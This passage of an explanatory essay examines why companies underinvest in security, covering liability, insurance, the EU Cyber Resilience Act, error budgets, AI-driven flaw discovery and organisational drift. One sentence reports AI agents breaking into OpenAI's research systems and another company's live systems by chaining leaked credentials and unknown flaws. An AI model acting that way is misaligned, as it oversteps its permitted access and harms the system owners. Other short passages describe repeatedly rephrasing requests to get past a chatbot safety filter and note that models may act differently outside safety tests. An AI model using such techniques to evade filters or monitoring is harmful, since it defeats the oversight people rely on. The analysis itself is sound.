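*How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026), a newer study, found larger effects. It compared the accounts of American public companies that had incidents between 2014 and 2025, 338 incidents in all, with those of similar companies in the same industry, from four quarters before each incident to four quarters after. Two quarters after an incident, selling and administrative expenses were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 13%. The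 median affected company spent $207 million a quarter on these expenses, so a 7% increase would be about $14.5 million in one quarter, more than 70 times Romanosky's typical cost. However, public companies are larger than most, and the increase may include spending on improvements that will prevent later incidents.

The financial effects differed greatly by type of attack. After data breaches, companies borrowed and invested more but had no lasting fall in operating income. Their liabilities were about 13% higher three quarters after the breach, although a company that borrows to buy equipment has not lost the amount it borrowed. After ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment, earnings fell while liabilities hardly changed. Mutallimov and colleagues tested many accounting measures over several quarters, so some individual results may be due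 to chance. The overall pattern makes sense, however, because a company whose systems are locked may be unable to sell anything.

Share prices should in principle reflect lost customers and future lawsuits as well as immediate costs, but studies disagree about how security incidents affect them. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* covers incidents from 2012 to 2022. It corrects for any rise in volatility around an incident and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together, both of which can make chance movements look like real effects. After these corrections, incidents in general had no statistically significant effect, but companies that had data breaches lost an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $1.9 billion. Those figures imply a company worth about $146 billion, so the dollar figure describes some of the world's largest companies.

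Other researchers found that incidents generally hurt share prices. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* puts the average loss at $309 million on the day an attack becomes public. Companies suffering their first attack lost more than those that had suffered several, which the study attributes to investors overreacting. If that is right, some of the loss may be temporary.

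*Discerning Cyber Risk*, by the investor adviser ISS, covers the Russell 3000 index of American companies from 2022 to 2024. It found that the shares of companies reporting significant incidents did nearly 5% worse than the market on average. The gap reached 8.5% in finance and 8.3% in health care, according to a summary in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (2026), which describes these results as correlations. A company's shares may fall over several months for many other reasons, and a badly run company may have both weak security and weak profits.

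Low spending may well be rational for companies that face mostly small incidents. The case for it is much weaker for a large company with sensitive data. If such a company had a 5% chance each year of a breach that cost its shareholders $1.9 billion, its expected loss would be $95 million a year, which could justify a large security budget. Whether it should spend more would still depend on how much another dollar reduced that 5% chance, which none of these studies measured. The studies also measured only losses to companies and their shareholders, so they can't be used to work out how much spending would be best for society.

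### Mistakes and gaps in incentives

A company can spend too little on security in two ways, which need different remedies. It may spend less than is good for itself, because it misjudges the risk or because its managers have other priorities. It may also spend the right amount for itself but leave other people exposed. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this second problem "rational underinvestment".

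In the worked example, a company that spent only $300,000 could cut its own expected costs by about $236,000 by raising its spending to $607,000. Better information or better management could be enough to bring about this increase, since the company would gain from it. Even with an accurate forecast, the company would have no financial reason to go further and spend $1.48 million, because the extra spending would cost it more than it saved.

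Correcting mistakes can still help outsiders a great deal. When the company raises its spending from $300,000 to $607,000, outsiders' expected loss falls by $2.17 million, compared with a further $1.56 million when spending rises from there to the social optimum. The first dollars spent remove the most risk, both for the company and for outsiders. If many companies are making mistakes, advice about basic security could therefore prevent a lot of harm to outsiders, even without changing incentives.

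Outsiders often find it difficult to tell which problem a company has. Leaving a tested patch uninstalled for months is a mistake if installing it would cost less than the company stands to lose. If most of the harm would fall on strangers, the delay may suit the company. Anderson also described managers who knowingly buy inferior products from well-known suppliers because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. This is rational for the manager but a mistake for the company, and making the company pay for outsiders' losses might not correct it.

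### Liability and insurance

The most direct way to close the gap is to make the company pay for the harm it could have prevented. If the company in the example had to compensate outsiders for all $40 million, its own potential loss would be $50 million, and it would choose to spend $1.48 million. A regulator would not need to know α or decide which controls the company should use.

In practice, liability is often incomplete. Victims may not know whose failure exposed their data, or may find it too expensive to sue. If they recovered half of their losses, the company would face a loss of $30 million and spend about $1.12 million on security. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so one with $20 million in assets would lose at most that amount and spend about $900,000. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate how much external harm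 courts already make companies bear.

Cash machines provide some evidence of how liability affects security. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson, who had surveyed cash-machine fraud, reported that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud.

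American banks also spent less on security than European banks, but they used the money more effectively. In the Gordon–Loeb model, liability raises L, the company's loss from a breach, so the company should spend more. The cash-machine case suggests that liability can also raise α, the effectiveness of that spending, since a bank that has to pay for fraud has reason to find out which measures prevent it. Someone who measured only security budgets could have concluded that the American liability rule had failed.

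The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks and criminals may have differed in other ways, so it cannot show how much of the difference the rule caused. Cash machines are also a favourable case for liability because the bank runs the system, the loss is an exact sum, and the customer knows which bank to blame. A person whose stolen data is used in a fraud years later may not know which of a dozen companies lost it.

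Liability works best when it falls on someone who can prevent the harm. Anderson cited a proposal by the economist Hal Varian to charge network operators for attacks that flood websites with traffic from their networks. The operators could then press their users to install protective software, or include it in the subscription. Victims would not have to find and sue thousands of people who did not know that criminals were using their computers.

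Insurance can reinforce these incentives if premiums depend on a company's security. RAND reported that Romanosky favoured lower premiums for companies that take certain precautions. A company will adopt a control that costs $50,000 a year and lowers its premium by $60,000, even if its managers have no opinion about the risk of a breach. An insurer that handles claims from many companies may also know better than any one of them which controls work.

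A company with full insurance cover gains little from preventing a breach if its premium does not depend on its security. Insurance also cannot close the gap between private and social cost without liability. If nobody can make a company pay for outsiders' losses, its insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of those losses.

In a 2016 study, Romanosky reported finding no evidence that insured companies were improving their defences, but thought that insurers might already be shaping security practice across the United States. More than 70 insurers were selling cyber policies there, with about $2 billion in premiums, according to a passage from the study reproduced by the security site OODA Loop.

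### Mandates and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A mandate requires companies to take certain precautions whether or not doing so is profitable. It can prevent harm that victims could never trace or prove, and it can help buyers by removing the worst products from the market. Its main weakness is that someone has to decide what to require. If they choose work that prevents little harm, companies will spend money without making anyone much safer.

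An example from Anderson shows why the choice of work matters. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours.) A rule that doubled the defender's testing would raise the chance only to about 2%. Anderson suggested that one change, such as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program), might remove half of the dangerous bugs at once, or that engineers could keep the critical part of a system small enough to find its bugs. Requirements about design may therefore achieve more than requirements about hours or budgets.

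The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, including baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. As Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains, manufacturers will then have to design products to be secure and sell them with secure default settings. They will also have to assess risks and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products will need the CE mark, which shows that they meet EU requirements.

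These duties address both problems Anderson described. A manufacturer will have to protect people whose losses it would not otherwise bear, and a buyer will be able to assume a minimum level of security without understanding the product. How much buyers can learn from the mark will depend on how strictly anyone checks it, as experience with the Common Criteria suggests.

Only part of the Act applies so far. Rules for the bodies that assess products took effect on 11 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, and manufacturers' reporting duties followed on 11 September. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For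 severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

Manufacturers file these reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version accepts reports only through a web form, so companies cannot yet connect their own systems to it. A report goes to a national response team, which passes it to teams in other countries where the product is on sale. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. This gives users a chance to protect themselves after a problem appears, but it does not let buyers compare the security of products before they buy.

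The reporting duties cover products already on the market. The main duties will apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, so many older devices may remain in use without meeting the new standards. The Act also exempts some products, including medical devices and motor vehicles. Software used only through a browser does not count as a product, but the Act can cover an online service that is part of one, such as the service that lets an owner control a smart lock remotely. The Act will therefore affect companies that sell only web services less than those that sell devices or installed software.

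National authorities enforce the Act. Its main duties have not yet begun, so there is no evidence from it on whether a broad mandate makes products more secure. The reporting duties alone could increase security budgets even if they prevented no breaches, because a company needs staff who can recognise an incident and report it within a day.

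## Rules that divide engineers' time

After a company sets its engineering budget, it still has to decide whether each engineer should build features or fix flaws in a given week. Product developers and reliability engineers often disagree about this, because companies judge developers on how fast they release features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its book on reliability engineering, warns that an informal compromise may only reflect which side negotiates better. Companies therefore adopt rules that settle some of these disputes in advance.

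### Error budgets

Product managers set an error budget by choosing a target for how often a service should work. The budget is the gap between that target and 100%. A monitoring system measures how often the service works, and developers can release features as long as some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target gives a service a budget of 43.2 minutes of failure. Suppose a bug takes the service down for 50 minutes on the tenth day. The service has used 116% of its budget, and releases stop. If the company counts by calendar month, releases resume about 20 days later, when the budget resets. The same outage on the 29th would stop releases for only a day or so. Google Cloud (2018) therefore recommends a rolling window, which covers the most recent days. With a 30-day window,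 releases stop for about 30 days no matter when the outage happens, because the budget recovers only when the outage drops out of the window.

Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) sets out a model policy for an imaginary game service at Google. A freeze stops all changes except security fixes and emergency repairs. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or mistake used up the budget, but it may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network failure. A single incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget (about eight minutes of downtime at 99.9% availability) requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

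A freeze delays the product team's finished features. If developers keep writing features during the freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and Google Cloud warns that some will almost inevitably break the service when releases resume.

How well the rule works depends on who controls the target. Google notes that reliability engineers need the authority to stop a launch, and that a team struggling to release features may choose a looser target. Loosening the target can be sensible, since some targets are too strict, but it also lets people who want faster releases avoid the rule.

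Google's method for choosing an availability target mainly reflects the company's own interests. In one of its examples, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in about $900 more. If the improvement costs more than that, Google would not make it. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. Google sets stricter targets for business customers, sometimes with contractual penalties, but people without a contract have no such protection.

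### The 50% cap on operational work

According to Google's *Eliminating Toil*, each reliability engineer should spend less than half their time on operational work, such as answering alerts and running routine scripts. This work keeps a service running but does not improve it. The rest of their time is for projects with lasting results, such as automating a common repair.

The cap reserves time for automation, which can keep the workload from growing. Google's *Introduction* to the subject explains that if engineers handle every problem by hand, a company eventually needs twice as many of them when a service's traffic doubles. Automation is easy to postpone because unanswered alerts cause more immediate trouble.

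In Google's surveys, reliability engineers spent about 33% of their time on operational work on average, although some reported 80%. Much of this work comes from being on call. An engineer typically spends one week of each rotation as the main responder and another as the backup, so each engineer on a team of six is on call at least a third of the time. A team of four would reach the 50% limit through on-call duty alone, so the limit also discourages companies from running a service with a very small team.

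When a team exceeds the cap, Google sends the excess work back to the product developers, according to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*. The developers then have less time to build features, which gives them a reason to write software that needs less attention. Managers have some leeway because Google averages each engineer's time over several quarters or a year.

### Security reviews and release thresholds

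Security reviews can begin before anyone writes code. Google's template for design documents has sections on security and reliability, and filling them in can lead to a review several quarters before launch, according to *Design Tradeoffs*. The product team spends time writing the document and the reviewers spend time reading it, but changing a design usually takes much less work than changing a finished product. If the reviewers can only give advice, the product team can go ahead against it.

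Microsoft gives its reviewers more power. It requires all its development teams to follow its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which includes mandatory checks from the first requirements to the release. A central part of the SDL is the "bug bar", a fixed scale for the severity of security flaws.

*Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010* (Sullivan, 2010) explains why Microsoft wanted a fixed scale. Under an earlier system, engineers scored each flaw from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as how many users it affected, and averaged the scores. Sullivan imagines a developer and a tester scoring the same flaw in a website's administration page. The developer gives it 3.8, partly because few people use the page, while the tester gives it 10, partly because those people are administrators. If the developer found the flaw first, Microsoft might well release the product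 without fixing it.

With the bug bar, engineers record what a flaw lets an attacker do, whether it affects a server or a user's own computer, and who could exploit it. They then look up the severity in a table. For example, a flaw that lets an anonymous outsider run any program on a server is "critical", but it is only "important" if the attacker must log in first. A team can raise this rating but not lower it. The release date does not affect the rating, since attackers will exploit a flaw regardless of the team's schedule.

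Microsoft's 2012 guidance, *Phase 5*, describes how the company applied these ratings before a release. A security adviser led a final review that took between a few days and six weeks. Unfinished security work could delay the release, because a product with known security flaws could not pass unless the adviser accepted an exception. If the adviser and the product team could not agree, the team had to meet the requirement or ask senior executives to decide.

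### Deadlines, specialists and secure defaults

Engineers also find flaws in products that are already on sale. Microsoft generally issues a security update for Windows if a flaw defeats one of the system's intended protections and is severe enough. Otherwise, it normally considers fixing it in the next version.

Microsoft's current advice to other developers, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, recommends setting deadlines for fixing serious flaws and never relaxing the severity thresholds. A team that cannot meet a deadline must ask for an exception, with a repair plan and an expiry date. Managers have to accept the risk openly, and more serious risks need approval from more senior managers. If the exception expires before the team has fixed the flaw, the team must ask again.

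A deadline for fixing serious flaws commits a team to an amount of work the team does not control. If 10 serious flaws arrive each week and each takes eight hours to fix and test, the team needs two full-time engineers to keep up. If 20 arrive, it needs four, and two more people have to stop building features. Extending the deadline from 30 to 90 days gives the team more time at first, but in the long run the team still has to fix flaws as fast as they arrive.

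Placing security specialists in product teams can prevent some of these flaws. Google has security champions, and Microsoft's July 2026 progress report, *Securing our future*, describes deputy CISOs who help hold the company's divisions accountable. A product team that appoints a champion gives up part of an experienced engineer's time. If each of the 7,500 champions in the BSIMM14 study spent a tenth of the working week on security, they would do as much work as 750 full-time specialists, about a fifth of what the firms' actual specialists do. But a champion who reports to a product manager may lose that time when a launch approaches, so this arrangement protects security work less than a threshold that can block the release.

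Secure defaults save effort because teams don't each have to solve the same problem. Google built a shared framework for web applications that prevents developers from accidentally introducing many common types of flaw. The framework also automates much of the work of setting up and releasing a new service, which has made it popular with developers.

Suppose 200 teams would each spend 50 hours a year guarding against one type of flaw, or 10,000 hours in total. If a central team can build the protection into a shared framework in 3,000 hours, the company saves 7,000 hours in the first year. With fewer than 60 teams, the central work would take more hours than it saved that year. The central team does most of the work, although product teams may have to move older code to the framework. A team can bypass the default by building outside the framework, unless the company forbids this. At Microsoft,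 defaults prevent 83% of the automated systems that build its software from downloading components from unapproved sources, so the protection is still incomplete.

### Why error budgets do not transfer directly

An error budget suits reliability better than security because a monitoring system can count failed requests but may miss a breach. A thief may copy a database without disrupting the service. If a company allowed itself two breaches a year and detected none, it would not know whether it had stayed within the limit. The rule could also discourage teams from improving their detection, since they would find more breaches and might have to stop their releases.

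An average failure rate is also a poor measure of risk when an adversary can search for the worst case. Suppose a chatbot's safety filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. They can then reuse or publish that wording, and the filter will do little to stop people who use it, even if it still blocks 99.9% of ordinary attempts.

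Finally, an error budget works only if small failures are tolerable and a large one can be made up for later. A service can recover from a 50-minute outage, but freezing releases for a month cannot undo a data theft. Google considers it appropriate to shut down a whole address book service if it shows one user's private contacts to another, whereas engineers can fix occasionally missing profile pictures while the service runs. For the worst harms that AI developers try to prevent, the only acceptable budget may be zero, in which case it would give engineers no warning before the first disaster.

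Companies can respond by measuring preventive work instead of failures. Before any attack happens, they can measure how long a team takes to install a patch or what share of systems has a particular protection. A company could stop a team's feature releases whenever the team leaves a critical flaw unfixed past its deadline, as it would when an error budget runs out. This is a reasonable rule for basic security, because engineers know that unpatched flaws and weak logins let attackers in.

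These measures can still miss the gaps that an attacker would use. Microsoft reports that phishing-resistant logins protect 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices. In a company with a million such combinations, that rate would leave 300 unprotected.

Separate coverage figures also do not show whether the gaps coincide. Suppose a company has 10,000 systems and three protections, each covering 95% of the systems. Only about one system lacks all three if the gaps are independent, but 500 do if each protection misses the same neglected systems. Microsoft attributes the most serious security failures to this kind of overlap, which lets attackers combine several weaknesses.

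A team can also improve its patching times by fixing the easy flaws first. If it fixes 95 flaws in three days and leaves five for a year, its median time is still three days. Patching times also cover only known flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes how AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and another company's live systems by combining several weaknesses, including leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws.

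AI developers could measure the share of a model's activity they monitor, or the share of planned tests they complete before a release. This would show whether they had done the work, but not whether it was enough. Engineers can usually check that a patch closes a particular flaw, whereas a model that passes a safety test may behave differently in another situation. Leading measures like these can therefore replace outage counts fairly well for basic security, but much less well for AI safety.

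### More code and more to review

AI coding tools could free engineers for preventive work but also create more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it accepted. The researchers used records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and roughly doubled after nine months of use.

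At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 2.1 times as many new features. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. Output gains were small and statistically insignificant in codebases from before 2022, where many long-standing flaws are likely to be.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of proposed changes. It rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

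The number of changes without human review grew much faster than their share of all changes. At the old rate, 11 of every 100 changes had no human reviewer. With 310 changes, 32% had none, which is 99 changes, or nine times as many. People also commented on a smaller share of changes, 21% instead of 39%, but on more changes in total.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because developers usually reverse a change when something visibly breaks, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Unlimited tool budgets and many new projects also made the company unusually favourable for AI, so He and colleagues consider its gains an upper bound rather than an industry average.

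Faster coding also affects error budgets. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. If each change is still as likely to cause an outage, doubling the number of changes doubles the amount of the budget they use. A company would then have to make each change safer or accept more frequent freezes, and some of the time AI saves writing code would go into testing it.

### Whether finding or fixing flaws is the bottleneck

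AI has also made it much easier to find flaws. Microsoft built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, access rights and network together, looking for weaknesses that an attacker could combine. The company's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings, so they waste little time on false alarms. That figure does not measure how many flaws the system misses.

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is especially good at finding software flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November, the number of flaws publicly disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. AI did not cause all of the increase. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that organisations that catalogue flaws had also expanded their work and added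 old records.

Open-source projects have fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic's programme has found them. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security company Tuskira's analysis of 1,596 confirmed flaws that the programme reported over about nine weeks. The programme found about 25 flaws a day, while the projects fixed about 1.5 a day. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but only about 6% of the flaws had a patch when Tuskira checked. The true share may be higher because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports were only days or weeks old. Still, even five times as many repairs would have left most of the flaws open.

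A company must test each patched version of the software it uses before installing it, which commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help its 3,000 existing staff with patching, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. Its chief executive expects the work to decrease once the bank has cleared the backlog.

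Rushing a security fix can replace a security problem with a reliability problem. A classified network at the US National Security Agency went down on 17 November 2026, and the director of national intelligence blamed patches meant to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) also lists outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, but there is no comparable evidence that security patches caused those. Thurgood's policy lets security fixes continue during a freeze, but if a fix causes an outage, the outage could still use up the error budget and delay a product team's features.

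Poor reports also take up time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws because they received too many bad ones. Google suspended its own rewards for flaws in open-source software on 1 October 2026 for a similar reason, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Even accurate reports can be redundant. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system's core, complained that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs, as Kundu writes in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*.

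AI can also speed up repairs. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in its Chrome browser in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Microsoft uses automation to patch about three million flaws a month in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*, Torvalds reported in November that fixes were outpacing new bug reports in one part of Linux. He thought that most other parts had not got there yet. More AI-written fixes also mean more to review. The Linux reviewer Lorenzo Stoakes gave up some duties that month, complaining that poor AI-written submissions made up about half of what he saw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

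Only some new flaws need urgent repair. In June, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted that the workload would roughly double for people who maintain code but stay steady for those who patch running systems, because attackers use only a small share of flaws. FIRST expected about 66,000 disclosed flaws for the year, and the actual number is already far higher. If the urgent share stays the same, the number of urgent flaws rises with the total. Bank of America's use of extra contractors also suggests that the load has not been steady everywhere.

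Fixing flaws now seems to be the bottleneck for most organisations, especially checking, testing and installing the repairs. AI can write many of the patches, but people still do much of the checking. Finding flaws still matters because nobody knows how many remain. In November, a small company used AI to find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that many large businesses use. But a company with a long list of confirmed flaws would probably gain more from assigning another engineer to repairs than to finding more.

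Companies also need a better rule for what to fix first, because they have more confirmed flaws than engineers can fix quickly. Tuskira recommends asking whether the flawed code runs, who can reach it, whether there are signs of an attack, and whether another defence already blocks it. Engineers use the answers to decide whether to fix the flaw immediately, schedule the repair or record a decision to wait. This takes less time than treating every severe flaw as an emergency, but a company cannot answer the first question if it does not know what software it runs.

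## Why preventive work loses priority inside a company

A company can have good rules for deciding which flaws to fix first and still leave them unfixed. One reason is that it has little financial incentive to prevent losses that fall on other people. But companies also neglect preventive work that would pay for itself. Researchers have traced this to how companies measure and credit work and how they respond to warning signs. This neglect also depends on how much authority companies give the people responsible for prevention.

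### Work that managers can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The employee finds all tasks equally tiring per hour, so they will split their time between two tasks only if an extra hour of either earns the same.

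Let t₁ and t₂ be the effort that the employee puts into two tasks, C(t₁ + t₂) the personal cost of that effort, and α₁ and α₂ the bonus for each unit. An employee who does some of both tasks chooses effort so that

α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂.

If the employer cannot measure the second task, it cannot pay a bonus for it, so the bonus rate α₂ is zero. The rate for the first task, α₁, must then also be zero, or the employee will abandon the second task. When the second task is essential, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly. The model assumes that employees will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work between the tasks as the employer asks.

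Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week between building new features and hardening, which means making existing software more resistant to attack. A feature takes eight hours and is worth $1,600 to the company. Hardening for h hours a week prevents expected losses of $1,600 × √h. The best split is 24 hours of features and 16 of hardening, because at that point another hour of either is worth $200. The company then introduces a bonus of $80 for each feature.

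| | Features | Hardening | Value of features | Losses prevented | Bonus | Net value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 24 hours | 16 hours | $4,800 | $6,400 | $0 | $11,200 |
| Bonus for features | 40 hours | 0 hours | $8,000 | $0 | $400 | $7,600 |

Managers would see the engineer finish five features a week instead of three. The company would be $3,600 a week worse off but would not notice until the incidents that hardening would have prevented began.

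The company could drop the bonus or reserve 16 hours a week for hardening. It could also split the work into separate jobs, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when some tasks are much easier to measure than others. In a team of five such engineers, three could build features for a bonus while two did only hardening on a fixed salary. This reasoning supports a dedicated security team. But some hardening is only possible while writing a feature, and the three engineers with the bonus would have no reason to do it.

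The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from outside engineering. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. These patterns fit the model but do not show how engineers behave. A closer case is the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review became less common as developers pursued a target for merged code changes. But AI tools were producing so many changes that reviewers might have fallen behind even without the target.

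Few companies pay engineers by the feature, but a promotion can work like a bonus if managers award it for visible results. However, rewarding feature work does not always draw effort away from preventive work, because the two sometimes help each other. In the model, if effort on one task makes another easier, a bonus for the first increases effort on both. For example, engineers who adopt Google's shared web framework for speed also get its protections. Companies can also reward preventive work directly, as Microsoft did when it added security to its performance reviews, though engineers may then concentrate on the security work their reviewers can see.

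### Credit for problems that never happened

Even a manager who watches an engineer closely cannot see the breach that the engineer's work prevented. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why so few improvement programmes lasted. It draws on more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors, and its title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

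Repenning and Sterman describe a "capability trap" that begins when a team falls behind schedule and skips maintenance. The team immediately has more time for production, but the equipment takes months to deteriorate. Breakdowns then increase, and repairs take up the time the team could have spent on maintenance, so the next round of breakdowns is worse.

The same thing can happen to a software team. Suppose ten engineers work a total of 400 hours a week, with 80 spent on emergencies, 40 on maintenance and 280 on features. That much maintenance is just enough to keep emergencies from growing. Each month without any maintenance adds 20 hours to the weekly emergency work. The team stops all maintenance to meet a deadline.

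| | Emergencies | Maintenance | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 80 hours | 40 hours | 280 hours |
| First month | 80 hours | 0 hours | 320 hours |
| Second month | 100 hours | 0 hours | 300 hours |
| Third month | 120 hours | 0 hours | 280 hours |
| Seventh month | 200 hours | 0 hours | 200 hours |

Over the first three months, the team spends 7% more time on features than before, so a manager judged each quarter looks successful. Recovery takes time away from features first and gives it back later. If 80 hours of maintenance a week would shrink emergencies as fast as they had grown, a team that started this maintenance in the seventh month would have only 120 hours a week left for features and would need six months to bring emergencies back to their old level.

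Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who thinks the staff are lazy and demands more output. Each employee then spends six more hours a week on production, two gained by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours and concludes that pressure works, overestimating its effect by a factor of three. When output later falls, the manager applies more pressure. Staff in the companies they studied learned to hide problems, and engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

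Promotions can make the trap permanent. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen by rescuing troubled projects. People who rise this way tend to favour others who do the same, and someone whose projects never needed rescuing has fewer visible achievements.

The chemical company Du Pont found signs of the trap when it compared itself with competitors in 1991. It spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Much of the money went to urgent repairs. A company can have a large budget for preventive work and still do little prevention, which is another reason to distrust security budgets as a measure of effort.

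Repenning and Sterman built their theory from the same cases they use to support it, and they studied companies that were trying to improve, so the cases do not show how common the trap is. The theory also fits reliability better than security. Neglected pumps break down often enough for an attentive manager to notice a trend. A company that neglects security may go years without a breach, so it can keep neglecting security even when no emergencies are crowding out maintenance.

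### Gradual drift

Work can become less safe during long quiet periods. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes everyday work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers' demands for efficiency move work away from financial failure, and employees' search for easier methods moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both tend to move it towards unsafe operation.

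People often cannot tell how close they are to that edge, because dangerous systems have several layers of defence. When someone weakens one layer, the others usually hold and nothing happens. Suppose a company faces 20 serious attacks a year and has three independent defences, each of which stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. One attack in 1,000 succeeds, and the company has a 98% chance of avoiding a breach that year. If a team switches off one defence to save time, one attack in 100 succeeds, ten times as many as before. The company still has an 82% chance of avoiding a breach, so the team will probably conclude that the defence was unnecessary. If a second team switches off another defence for the same reason, the chance falls to 12%.

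Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and companies had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the choice of port, each trying to save time or money. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process at NASA, which she called the normalization of deviance. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known about problems with the seals since the late 1970s. Engineers kept fixing problems and finding new ones until, as Vaughan told Astronomy magazine, accepting the failure was "normal and routine for them".

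Vaughan found that nobody involved in the decision to launch Challenger had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book. The usual explanation had been that managers under pressure to launch knowingly overrode their engineers. Punishment might deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk, but it will do little to deter one who sincerely believes the risk is acceptable. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated, and its report echoed the findings on Challenger, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

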